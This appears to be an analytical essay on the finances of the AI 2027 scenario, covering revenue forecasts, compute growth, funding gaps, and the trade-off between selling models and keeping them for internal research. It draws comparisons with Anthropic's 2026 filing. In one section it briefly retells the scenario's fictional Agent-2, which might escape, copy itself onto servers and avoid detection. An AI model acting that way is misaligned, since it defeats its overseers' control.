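Customers are also paying less than FutureSearch assumed. According to FutureSearch's summary of Anthropic's stock-market filing, business-plan users who don't use Claude Code spend less than $75 a month on average, while the heaviest 5 percent of Claude Code users spend about 20 times as much. Even those heavy users therefore spend less than $1,500 a month, under a sixth of the $10,000 assumed for an AI software developer. At $1,500 a month, it would take about 3.5 million such users to produce $62.6 billion a year. Coding agents have sold well as tools that programmers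 use heavily, rather than as replacements for programmers.

FutureSearch's biggest mistake was to treat the API and agents as separate businesses, when the API is one of the main ways to sell agents. Another company can build a coding agent on Anthropic's model, for example, and pay Anthropic for every token it uses. The Information reported that most of Anthropic's revenue came from developers using its API, largely for coding. FutureSearch did have good reasons to doubt the API business in 2025. Prices were falling quickly, and earlier revenue estimates had been too high. According to FutureSearch's *OpenAI's Financials*, a widely cited report put OpenAI's API run rate at $1 billion in early 2024, but the group's own estimate of about $500 million proved much more accurate.

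Subscriptions brought Anthropic only $3.2 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Most of the other 80 percent presumably came from charges for usage, including use through the API. Usage brought in this much despite falling prices, partly because customers would pay more for the best model. Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens of output for its top model, double the price of its previous top line. If usage made up the same 80 percent of sales in July, it was bringing in about $52 billion a year, not far from the breakdown's figure for agents. The filing gives no revenue figure for Claude Code, so it's hard to tell how much of that usage came from agents rather than ordinary software that calls a model once and shows the answer.

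## How AI 2027 turns revenue into computing power

OpenBrain's computing power grows about 40-fold between the end of 2024 and December 2027. Dean derives this growth from chip production, not from sales, so AI 2027 assumes that OpenBrain reinvests its revenue in compute but doesn't model that step. Only a rough consistency check links the two, by showing that revenue and the cost of the compute are similar.

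### From chip factories to OpenBrain

Dean estimates that the world had 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and will have 100 million at the end of 2027. The stock grows about 2.25-fold a year because chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories make 1.65 times as many. The two bottlenecks in production are advanced packaging, which connects processors to fast memory, and the supply of that memory. Dean expects raw capacity for both to double every year, then divides that growth by 1.2 because each generation of chips is harder to make. Silicon wafers don't become a bottleneck until after 2027. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3 percent of the most suitable production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

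OpenBrain's share of this stock rises from 5 percent to 20 percent. Dean uses OpenAI as the starting point and estimates that it had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024. With 20 percent of 100 million H100e, OpenBrain has 20 million, 43 times OpenAI's 2024 total. If its share had stayed at 5 percent, it would have 5 million.

Roughly a tenfold increase comes from the factories, which supply everyone, and a fourfold increase comes from OpenBrain's growing share. OpenBrain's own sales could plausibly explain the second increase but not much of the first. In Dean's totals, the world spends $2 trillion on AI datacentres from 2025 to 2027, ten times OpenBrain's revenue over that period, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere.

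### Shares of the world's compute

For the 2027 shares, Dean assumes, as an illustration, that OpenAI is the leading company. The figures for Google, Meta and China include only the compute they use to develop general AI.

| Developer | Share, December 2024 | Share, December 2027 | H100e, December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (as OpenBrain) | 5% | 20% | 20M |
| Google | 6% | 16% | 16M |
| xAI | 2% | 12% | 12M |
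| China, all developers | 2–3% | 12% | 12M |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 11M |
| Meta | 4% | 6% | 6M |

The 12 percent figure for xAI is probably a mistake. In Dean's forecast, xAI uses only chips that it owns, and Dean elsewhere puts its share of ownership in 2027 at 9 percent. With the 12 percent figure, the shares of all the world's users add up to about 104 percent. Using 9 percent instead lowers the total to about 101 percent.

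Dean justifies the companies' compute shares in words, often citing revenue. Anthropic starts behind OpenAI because its lower revenue gives it less access to capital. Meta's share of the world's chips slips because the revenue from its mostly open models doesn't justify building as aggressively as its rivals. xAI grows thanks to "decent AI revenue" and Elon Musk's backing. These are reasonable arguments about direction, but they don't establish how many billions of dollars in sales it takes to gain a percentage point of the world's compute.

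Google's share rises instead because it devotes more of its chips to developing general AI. That proportion grows from about 30 percent in 2024 to 90 percent in 2027, while Google's ownership of the world's AI chips falls from 21 percent to 18 percent. Most of its other chips had been running services such as recommendation algorithms. Google can therefore nearly triple its share without selling any agents, as long as its existing business can spare the chips.

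In a footnote, Dean justifies modeling a single leading company by arguing that a lead in AI should compound, because revenue pays for more compute and AI automates the company's research. But Dean calls this relatively uncertain and adds that the leader's projections "can really be viewed as the top 1-3 AI companies". If three companies each had about 20 percent, OpenBrain's compute would still grow 40-fold, but it would have no compute advantage over the other two.

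Compute seems to be shifting towards the leading developers. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole, even though the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. Dean had expected it only to double that year.

### Compute costs and revenue

Dean's cost forecast starts from what OpenAI paid for compute in 2024. Commenting online as romeo, Dean explained that OpenAI reportedly had total costs of $8.7 billion that year, probably including about $6 billion for compute. At $2.50 an hour each, $6 billion would rent about 274,000 H100s for a year.

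For later years, Dean adjusts the 3.4-fold annual growth in OpenBrain's compute for falling prices and gets average spending growth of 2.4-fold a year. Dean's cost table rises slightly faster, reaching $100 billion in 2027, whereas growth of 2.4-fold a year from $6 billion would reach $83 billion.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| Compute cost | $6B | $16B | $40B | $100B |
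| Compute-to-revenue ratio | 1.50 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Revenue minus compute cost | –$2B | –$2B | $5B | $40B |
| Compute spending, second series | $5.4B | $12.5B | $30B | $120B |
| Ratio, second series | 1.35 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The ratio in the third row halves in three years, which one would not expect if OpenBrain put everything it earned into chips. At the 2024 ratio, it would spend $210 billion on compute in 2027, more than twice what Dean projects.

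The last two rows come from another part of the same document, where Dean estimates how OpenBrain uses its compute. Dean puts quarterly spending in 2027 at $20 billion, $25 billion, $30 billion and $45 billion. According to a footnote that probably refers to these figures, they are measured by hourly rental cost. That doesn't explain the difference, because Dean also used a rental price to interpret the $6 billion for 2024.

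The two series differ most on prices in 2027. OpenBrain uses an average of 4 million H100e in 2026 and 10.75 million in 2027. In the main series, the cost of using one H100e for a year falls from $10,000 to about $9,300. In the second series, it rises from $7,500 to about $11,200. Dean expects fierce competition for chips to slow the improvement in computing power per dollar in 2027, but only to 1.2-fold. A price increase of almost 50% doesn't fit that forecast, so the main series seems more reliable. In the second series, compute also takes a larger share of revenue in 2027 than in 2026, so the company's position gets worse just as the takeoff begins.

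### Why reinvestment is an assumption

If OpenBrain reinvested the $40 billion left over in 2027, it could rent another 4.3 million H100e at $9,300 a year each, increasing its average compute for the year by 40 percent. If factories couldn't make that many more chips, OpenBrain would bid against its rivals and push up the price. Dean's forecast includes neither the extra compute nor the higher price.

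By June 2027 in the scenario, AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic research ten times faster, but *AI 2027* says that "compute is only scaling at the normal speed". The only sudden increase that anyone in the story considers would come from government action rather than sales. In August, the White House draws up a plan to take the datacentres of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20 percent to 50 percent.

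There are good reasons to forecast compute from chip production, as Dean does. Factories take years to expand, so over such a short period the supply of chips may limit the world's compute more than money does. Revenue forecasts were also much less certain than chipmakers' plans. But these reasons only apply to the tenfold growth in the world's stock. Each buyer's share of the chips depends heavily on what it can pay, so Dean's fourfold increase in OpenBrain's share is a judgment about how much OpenBrain can pay compared with other buyers.

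FutureSearch asked whether a leading lab could afford an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI. It concluded that revenue of $100 billion a year "would be sufficient to fund" the compute. FutureSearch gives no cost for that compute, but in Dean's quarterly figures OpenBrain spends $25 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2027, an annual rate of $100 billion. FutureSearch projects a revenue run rate of $99 billion at about the same time, which would cover the compute but leave nothing for staff or new datacentres. The position is somewhat better on Dean's main series, but FutureSearch's conclusion still leaves out large costs.

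### How much outside money the story needs

The biggest of these costs is OpenBrain's own datacentres. Dean expects the leading company to start building them in late 2026 and to spend about $90 billion by the end of 2027. That would buy 6 percent of the world's compute, or 6 million H100e at $15,000 each. The $90 billion doesn't include the cost of designing OpenBrain's own chips.

Revenue exceeds compute costs by only $45 billion over 2026 and 2027 combined. If the $90 billion is separate from those costs, OpenBrain is $45 billion short before paying wages.

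Some of the $90 billion is probably already counted in the compute costs. Dean calculates those costs from all the compute OpenBrain uses, including chips it owns, so they include rent that OpenBrain would in effect be paying itself. If OpenBrain adds its 6 million H100e steadily during 2027, it owns an average of 3 million that year. At $9,300 each, the double-counted rent is about $28 billion. The true overlap would be smaller, since OpenBrain still has to pay for electricity and maintenance.

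The compute costs total $140 billion for the two years. They can't include the full $90 billion, because that would leave only $50 billion for renting everything else, and OpenBrain needs about $112 billion for that.

OpenBrain also has costs other than compute. OpenAI's non-compute costs in 2024 were $2.7 billion, about two thirds of its revenue. Such costs should become a much smaller share of revenue as sales grow, but in *AI 2027* OpenBrain also pays billions of dollars for recordings of people doing long tasks, which it uses to train Agent-2. The table below assumes that non-compute costs fall to 20 percent of revenue.

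| 2026 and 2027 combined | No overlap | $28B overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $185B | $185B |
| Compute costs | $140B | $112B |
| Own datacentres | $90B | $90B |
| Shortfall before other costs | $45B | $17B |
| Other costs (20% of revenue) | $37B | $37B |
| Outside capital needed | $82B | $54B |

OpenBrain therefore needs between $54 billion and $82 billion from investors or lenders over the two years. If 2026 revenue were $35 billion, as in the scenario panel, instead of $45 billion, it would need about $8 billion more. Halving Dean's revenue forecast for both years would have a much larger effect. OpenBrain would have the same chips, but the smaller shortfall before other costs would rise from $17 billion to about $110 billion.

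These sums are small compared with OpenBrain's valuation, which AI Futures Project gives as $2.5 trillion for 2026 in the scenario. OpenBrain could raise all the money by selling 2 to 3 percent of itself. OpenAI, worth $500 billion in October 2025, would have to sell 11 to 16 percent to raise the same amount. OpenBrain's valuation does more than its revenue to close the funding gap, and AI Futures Project found that actual valuations were well behind the scenario's.

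### The owners of the rented chips

OpenBrain's fundraising is only part of the outside capital that pays for its compute. By December 2027 OpenBrain uses 20 percent of the world's compute but owns only 6 percent, so it rents the other 14 percent, or 14 million H100e, from companies that bought the chips. At Dean's prices for 2026 and 2027, those chips cost $210 billion to $280 billion.

This arrangement is in place from the start of *AI 2027*. In late 2025, OpenBrain's network of datacentres has 2.5 million H100e and has already cost $100 billion, about seven times the company's revenue for the year. This is more compute than Dean gives OpenBrain, since 9 percent of the world's stock at that time would be 1.6 million H100e. Microsoft, Google and Amazon lead the world's spending on datacentres, and they can pay for much of it from their other businesses.

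An owner that pays $15,000 to $20,000 for an H100e and rents it out for $9,300 a year gets its money back in about two years, before electricity and other running costs. Dean assumes chips last about four years. Building for OpenBrain is therefore a sensible investment if OpenBrain can keep paying its bills for at least two years, and a very bad one if it fails sooner and the owner has to find new customers in a weak market.

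*Comments on “AI 2027”* argues that the financing is implausible. It puts the capital spending under OpenBrain's control by 2027 at $400 billion, and points out that raising about that much would be the largest financial transaction in history, for part of a company that had never made a profit. The $400 billion figure is close to the combined cost of the owned and rented chips, $300 billion to $370 billion. But OpenBrain doesn't have to raise it all in one transaction, because several large companies buy most of the chips over several years.

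The critic's argument about profit is harder to answer. OpenAI had paid for its research mainly by selling shares, and the critic expects investors to stop buying them if profits never come, even if the company seems close to general AI. The critic also doubts that $140 billion of revenue would make OpenAI profitable. On Dean's main series, OpenBrain would make a profit of about $12 billion in 2027 if its other costs were 20 percent of revenue. But OpenAI, the critic notes, had agreed to give Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. The same agreement would cost OpenBrain $28 billion, leaving it with a loss of about $16 billion.

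Another commenter replied that a company like this loses money only because it spends so much on research, and could cut that spending if progress slowed. Its rivals would face the same shortage of capital, so it wouldn't necessarily fall behind them. This is a fair defence of OpenAI as a business, but it doesn't support the takeoff scenario, in which OpenBrain needs the research compute.

The critic concludes that the money may last if current growth in spending produces superhuman coders by 2027, but that if they take until 2028, funding could collapse and delay them to the mid-2030s or later. One of *AI 2027*'s writers was very sceptical that funding would fall so sharply, and expected AI that was close to general intelligence in 2027 to bring in more revenue and continued investment, even if growth slowed somewhat. Dean's figures can't settle this disagreement, because OpenBrain's compute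 in them would stay the same even if funding collapsed.

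## Selling agents or keeping compute for research in AI 2027

As OpenBrain gets closer to superintelligence, it uses a smaller share of its compute to serve customers and a larger share for its own research. In Dean's forecast, external deployment falls from 33 percent of compute in 2024 to 13 percent in late 2027, while research experiments rise from 4 percent to 35 percent.

| Share of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
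|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| External deployment | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
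| Average compute (H100e) | 250K | 1M | 4M | 7M | 9M | 12M | 15M |
| Serving customers (H100e) | 83K | 300K | 1.1M | 1.4M | 1.7M | 2.2M | 2.0M |

Rounding leaves two of the columns a point short of 100 percent. The last column describes the ending in which the race continues.

These shares are less certain than Dean's forecast of total compute. Dean calls them a best guess, and even the 2024 column is an estimate of how OpenAI divided its chips. Dean estimated that about 75,000 H100s served OpenAI's customers, and checked this against the chief executive's remark that the company was generating 100 billion words a day in February 2024. The two figures agree only if output grew after that as fast as Dean assumed and the chips ran at about 10 percent of their theoretical speed.

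Compute for every use also grows in absolute terms, which the shares don't show. Compute for experiments grows more than 500-fold, from 10,000 H100e to more than 5 million, while compute for customers grows about 24-fold. Experiments get the largest share of the extra compute because OpenBrain has plenty of AI researchers by then but still has to test their ideas. Running those researchers never takes more than 6 percent of compute, since adding more of them would leave less for their experiments.

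### Withholding models and withholding chips

The share of OpenBrain's compute that serves customers drops most sharply at the start of 2027, from 28 percent to 20 percent, when OpenBrain decides not to sell Agent-2, which can triple the pace of its algorithmic research. It also withholds Agent-3, and customers get no major release until the cheaper Agent-3-mini in July. Dean says OpenBrain delays its releases because the new models make its own research so much more productive.

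In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander describes a takeoff driven by software, in which AI improves algorithms quickly enough to reach superintelligence in about a year, even with a fixed amount of compute. He thinks real companies, too, probably won't release many new models during that year because "they'd rather spend those resources exploding faster". He says the public might not have very good AI products even when a datacentre is full of superintelligences.

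This explains why a company would limit the compute it gives to customers, but not why it would give them an older model. OpenBrain could use Agent-2 internally and also sell it, running customers' copies on the 1.4 million H100e that serve them in early 2027. Agent-2 might need more compute per task than Agent-1-mini, but OpenBrain could charge more for it. A release takes staff time for testing and support, which may be part of what Alexander means by resources. Apart from that staff time, OpenBrain needs a separate reason to keep the model secret.

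### Revenue per chip

Dean doesn't give the revenue per chip used to serve customers, but it can be calculated from the forecasts of revenue and compute. The table below uses Dean's main series for the cost of compute.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| Compute serving customers (H100e) | 83K | 300K | 1.12M | 1.81M |
| Revenue per H100e serving customers | $48,000 | $47,000 | $40,000 | $78,000 |
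| Cost of one H100e for a year | $24,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 | $9,300 |
| Revenue per dollar of serving compute | $2.00 | $2.90 | $4.00 | $8.30 |

Revenue per chip changes little until 2026, then nearly doubles in 2027, while OpenBrain reserves its best models for internal use. Dean describes compute for customers as growing roughly in proportion to revenue. That is fair for the years up to 2026, but in 2027 revenue triples while compute for customers grows by only about 60 percent.

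OpenBrain can triple its sales while moving chips into research only because each chip still serving customers earns much more than in 2026. If each chip earned only as much as in 2026, OpenBrain would need about 3.5 million H100e to bring in $140 billion, or 32 percent of its compute instead of 17 percent. The extra 1.7 million H100e would equal more than half of what it uses for research experiments in an average month of 2027.

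More efficient models could produce such an increase. Dean expects OpenBrain's most intelligent model to shrink from about 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 2 trillion during 2027, so the same chips could do far more work. But this raises revenue per chip only if OpenBrain doesn't have to pass the savings on to customers, and in the first half of the year its rivals are catching up with everything it sells.

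The timing within 2027 supports this doubt. OpenBrain earns $36 billion in the first half of the year and needs $104 billion in the second. At an annual rate, that is about $46,000 per chip before July and $101,000 afterwards, so nearly all of the increase comes after Agent-3-mini goes on sale. The chips become much more profitable when OpenBrain gives its customers a better model, which makes it harder to see why the company waits six months to release one.

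### When keeping a chip makes sense

Suppose OpenBrain has one more H100e and wants to do as much research as possible. It can use the chip for experiments, or it can use it to serve customers for a year and spend the revenue on renting other chips for research. At the 2027 average, the chip would bring in $78,000, enough to rent eight others at $9,300 each, or seven at the higher price in Dean's second cost series. If OpenBrain lost 40 percent of the revenue to other costs and a partner's share, it could still rent five.

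The condition for keeping a chip is therefore:

- Extra revenue the chip would earn from customers < cost of getting another chip for research in time

The value of the research doesn't appear in the condition because both choices produce research. If an experiment is very valuable, that is a reason to run eight instead of one. Even if research matters more than sales during a takeoff, that doesn't justify cutting sales as long as the revenue can buy more research than the cut would allow.

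Keeping the chip for research makes sense only if OpenBrain can't buy more chips, if new ones would arrive too late, or if one more chip serving customers would earn less than $9,300, which is 12 percent of the $78,000 average. This condition applies to small changes, since moving millions of chips would raise rents and lower the price of AI agents.

### Can a company buy more chips?

In 2026, chips were scarce and expensive, but companies could still get them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of compute to produce them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic made a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. SpaceX was willing to rent out chips even though it has its own frontier AI developer,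 which competes with Anthropic.

Anthropic also bought compute at short notice. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, according to Anthropic's amended filing, such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. The filing doesn't give the size of the premium, but a price eight times the normal one seems very unlikely. Sacra, which analyses private firms, estimates that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its total compute bill. At eight times the normal price, that would have bought only what normally costs $0.6 billion. Anthropic would then have had slightly less compute than in the previous quarter, if other prices stayed the same, while its revenue grew by 47 percent.

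An AI company could also get more compute by acquiring chips that other buyers would otherwise use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their share of the world's compute over the next few years, but continued growth after that would require an economic transformation. In Dean's forecast, ordinary businesses and other users outside the leading developers still have over a fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2027. A company earning $78,000 a year from each chip could outbid most of them.

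During a takeoff, OpenBrain could quickly lose access to compute, because it rents most of its chips and their owners may have their own AI projects. Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" over supplying Anthropic. If Google believed that superintelligence was months away, it might refuse to rent chips to OpenBrain at any price.

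Cash reserves are another reason to doubt that sales would bring in more chips. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, about 15 times its compute bill for the quarter. If a company with that much money still can't get enough chips, revenue from one more customer won't help it get more.

If a takeoff happens with a fixed supply of compute, the value of research does matter, because the company has to choose between selling a chip's output and using the chip for research. OpenBrain would have a good case for choosing research. Its valuation rises by $5.5 trillion between 2026 and October 2027, or about $600,000 for each chip that isn't serving customers. If research accounted for only an eighth of that rise, it would be worth about as much per chip as sales. This is a rough average and a poor guide to the value of one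 more chip, but it shows that Alexander's prediction makes sense in such a takeoff.

### Can the chips arrive in time?

New chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first use, with one quarter as the middle estimate. In a takeoff that lasts a year, this delay could take up much of the year.

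If one chip serving customers pays for eight others, selling produces more research unless the delay in getting the new chips takes up more than seven eighths of the time left. In January 2027, OpenBrain is 12 months from superintelligence, so keeping the chip for research would be better only if the delay exceeded ten and a half months. By October, with three months left, a delay of just over two and a half months would be enough.

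OpenBrain should therefore start moving chips from customers to research in about mid-September if the delay is one quarter, or in early June if it is two. The dates would be somewhat earlier if research in the spring speeds up everything that follows. They would be later if OpenBrain used its cash or borrowed money to rent chips before its customers paid.

This fits the last column of Dean's table well, since the number of chips serving customers falls by about 10 percent between the third and fourth quarters, but it doesn't fit the story in the first half of the year. OpenBrain holds back its models from January to June, when it still has time to turn revenue into more chips, and releases Agent-3-mini in July, when that time is running out.

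### Would one more chip find customers?

The next chip could earn less than the average because OpenBrain might have to cut its prices for everyone to sell more. If a 1 percent price cut increased usage by 2 percent, the next chip would earn half the average, about $39,000, which is still enough to rent four others. Its earnings would fall to $9,300 only if the same cut increased usage by about 1.14 percent.

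Anthropic's results don't suggest that its market was so close to saturated. Its quarterly revenue rose by more than $5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. According to Nolan, price reductions and discounts took away about $600 million, so higher usage brought in roughly ten times as much as lower prices cost. It's unclear from these figures how much of the usage the price cuts caused, but demand was strong at prices near the existing ones. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that most of Anthropic's revenue came from charges for tokens. When customers want more tokens than a company can produce, an extra chip can start earning money almost immediately.

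OpenBrain could run out of customers more easily in early 2027, because Agent-1-mini is a cheap version of a model that does poorly at long tasks, and companies need time to reorganise their work around agents. But weak demand for the older model would result from withholding Agent-2. OpenBrain could make much more profit from an additional chip by running Agent-2 on it, so low earnings from Agent-1-mini don't justify keeping Agent-2 secret.

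### Secrecy and security

The best commercial reason to withhold Agent-2 is probably that rivals could buy it. A model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research might also speed up research at other AI companies, even if they used it less well. OpenBrain would earn some money from them but lose part of its lead. Revenue per chip doesn't include this loss, which could far outweigh the rent on a few chips. The risk of helping rivals would also explain why OpenBrain changes its mind in July, when they have models nearly as good as its automated coder from January and have less to gain from buying one.

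In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's official reason for not releasing Agent-2 is safety. Its safety team finds that the model, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. But OpenBrain actually wants to concentrate on its own research. Only a small group inside the company, some government officials and Chinese spies know what the model can do.

Keeping a model off the market doesn't protect it from theft. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, even though OpenBrain has never released it. Customers who use a model over the internet don't receive its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, so the risk of losing the weights is largely separate from the decision to sell access. Secrecy does more to hide how far ahead OpenBrain is and to keep others from using the model's abilities than to prevent theft.

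Keeping Agent-3 internal also has political and practical advantages. It gives the American government more time before AI starts to replace workers. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but it covers only external deployment, so the institute never learns about the internal models. OpenBrain can also spend less effort preventing misuse of Agent-3, since only its own staff will use it.

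In AI 2027, OpenBrain withholds models over these concerns, including security, only until competition threatens its market position. A week before Agent-3-mini goes on sale, OpenBrain gives it to outside evaluators, whose early results suggest that it is extremely dangerous. One evaluator fine-tunes it on public biological data, after which it appears able to guide amateurs in designing a bioweapon. OpenBrain releases it anyway, relying on the model's strong resistance to jailbreaks.

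### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

OpenAI used much more of its compute for customers in 2025 than Dean expected. Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about half of the company's $16.3 billion in compute spending, which leaves about half for customers, compared with Dean's 30 percent. The customers' share would rise to 60 percent if one included the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which Epoch AI's high estimate puts at a quarter of OpenAI's own compute.

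OpenAI earned only about $1.60 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, compared with $2.90 in Dean's forecast for 2025. Its total revenue was close to the forecast, but earning it took far more compute, partly because OpenAI also serves hundreds of millions of free users. If OpenBrain earned only $1.60 per dollar of serving compute in 2027, it would need to spend almost $90 billion to reach $140 billion in revenue, leaving little of its $100 billion compute budget for research.

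Anthropic was closer to OpenBrain in 2025. Epoch AI says that most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, though it doesn't give an exact share. Anthropic could concentrate on research partly because it had less business to serve, with revenue of $4.5 billion, about a third of OpenAI's, so its research share isn't evidence that it was turning away customers.

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, explain that AI companies use a lot of compute before the final training run that produces a named model. They use it to run experiments of different sizes, generate data, test ideas and train models that they never release. Dean gives experiments only 5 percent of compute in 2025, and training runs 40 percent. If some of that training was exploratory, the shift towards experiments in 2027 is smaller than it looks in the table.

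### What serving a model earns

Anthropic's filing gives a lower limit on its 2026 margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves customers. Forlini reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter and had $11.6 billion in revenue. According to Sacra, revenue was 2.08 times spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter and 1.72 times in the next. Sacra points out that this spending covers more than serving customers, so the ratio doesn't give a gross margin.

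Even if every chip had served customers, though, Anthropic would have kept 52 percent of its revenue in the second quarter and 42 percent in the third. If half the chips had served customers, it would have kept 76 percent and 71 percent. All four figures fall within the 40 to 80 percent range that Epoch AI uses for Anthropic's gross margin.

Before the filing became public, the data company PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter, which now looks low. The estimate would fit the filing if Anthropic used all its compute to serve customers and spent another 8 percent of revenue on other costs of sales, such as payments to cloud companies. But Anthropic certainly used some of its compute for research, so the margin was probably higher unless those other costs were much larger.

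OpenBrain's margin on the same basis rises from 75 percent in 2026 to 88 percent in 2027. Anthropic's margin in the second quarter would have been close to the 2026 figure if it had split its compute evenly between customers and research. To match the 2027 figure, it would have to have earned its revenue with only about 25 percent of its compute in the second quarter, or 20 percent in the third. This is possible, since Anthropic doesn't disclose the split, but it seems unlikely for a company that was buying expensive compute at short notice to keep up with demand.

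Those purchases are the closest real example of the choice OpenBrain faces. Anthropic accepted lower margins and a small operating loss in the third quarter to get more compute. It could instead have protected its research by serving fewer customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. So far, then, a company with a plan much like OpenBrain's has tried to avoid choosing between customers and research by buying more compute.

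### How long models stayed internal

In 2025, AI companies kept new models internal for much less time before release than OpenBrain does in 2027. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's review of its 2025 predictions estimated that customers got the best coding agents about one month after the companies had them. The reader had understood *AI 2027* to imply a gap of at least four months for Agent-1, and one of the review's writers agreed that the actual gap had become very small. In the story, OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March 2027 and releases only a weaker version in July.

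The one-month figure is the reader's guess, based on the two months and 12 days between Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and on the assumption that Opus 4.6 didn't yet exist inside the company when Opus 4.5 came out. The short gaps in 2025 suggest that moderate help with research isn't enough to make companies stop selling their best models, especially when a competitor may release something similar within weeks. They don't rule out longer gaps later, since *AI 2027* predicts major delays only when AI makes research several times faster.

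Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic wasn't sure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. Amodei thought the delay hurt the company commercially, because Anthropic might otherwise have had the success that ChatGPT had.

### Anthropic's release pause

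In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said Anthropic would also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. He said the delay would give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

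From the outside, a release pause resembles OpenBrain's decision to withhold Agent-2, which OpenBrain also presents as a safety measure. But OpenBrain immediately uses Agent-2 for AI research, whereas Anthropic, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to a reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). These steps slow Anthropic's research, so a desire to speed it up is a poor explanation for the pause.

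The pause also went further than Anthropic's filing had led some readers to expect. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, the company would wait for the rest of the industry before slowing down. A month later, Anthropic acted alone on both training and releases.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough. AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because smaller-scale research continued.

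How much the release pause costs Anthropic commercially depends on how long it lasts. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so rivals could soon offer better models than those Anthropic sells. Anthropic would then face the same pressure that makes OpenBrain release Agent-3-mini, but it has made its next release depend on better safeguards.

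## Situational Awareness and its author's later trillion-dollar forecast

In *AI 2027*, a laboratory's sales grow alongside its compute and help pay for it. In *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), much larger companies are instead persuaded by AI sales to pay for the compute in advance.

*Situational Awareness* cites reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. It projects a run rate of about $10 billion for OpenAI by early 2025. Extending the trend "very naively", it estimates that a large technology company such as Microsoft, Google or Meta would reach a run rate of $100 billion from AI products and API sales in mid-2026.

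To show that $100 billion was possible, he used Microsoft Office, which had about 350 million paid subscribers. Suppose a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on:

- 350 million × ⅓ × $100 × 12 months = $140 billion a year

About 83 million subscribers, a quarter of the total, would be enough to bring in $100 billion. Aschenbrenner thought the price reasonable because the add-on would only have to save an average worker a few hours a month. Like FutureSearch's breakdown of agent sales, this calculation shows how many customers the forecast needs but gives little reason to expect that many.

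The extrapolation also rounds up generously. Doubling every six months from $2 billion in February 2024 gives about $8 billion a year later, not $10 billion. It gives $51 billion by the end of June 2026 and doesn't reach $100 billion until December 2026.

### Clusters that cost ten times more

A training cluster is a group of chips that a company can use together to train one model. Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster to become about ten times more powerful every two years.

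| Year | Cost of the largest cluster | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | Billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

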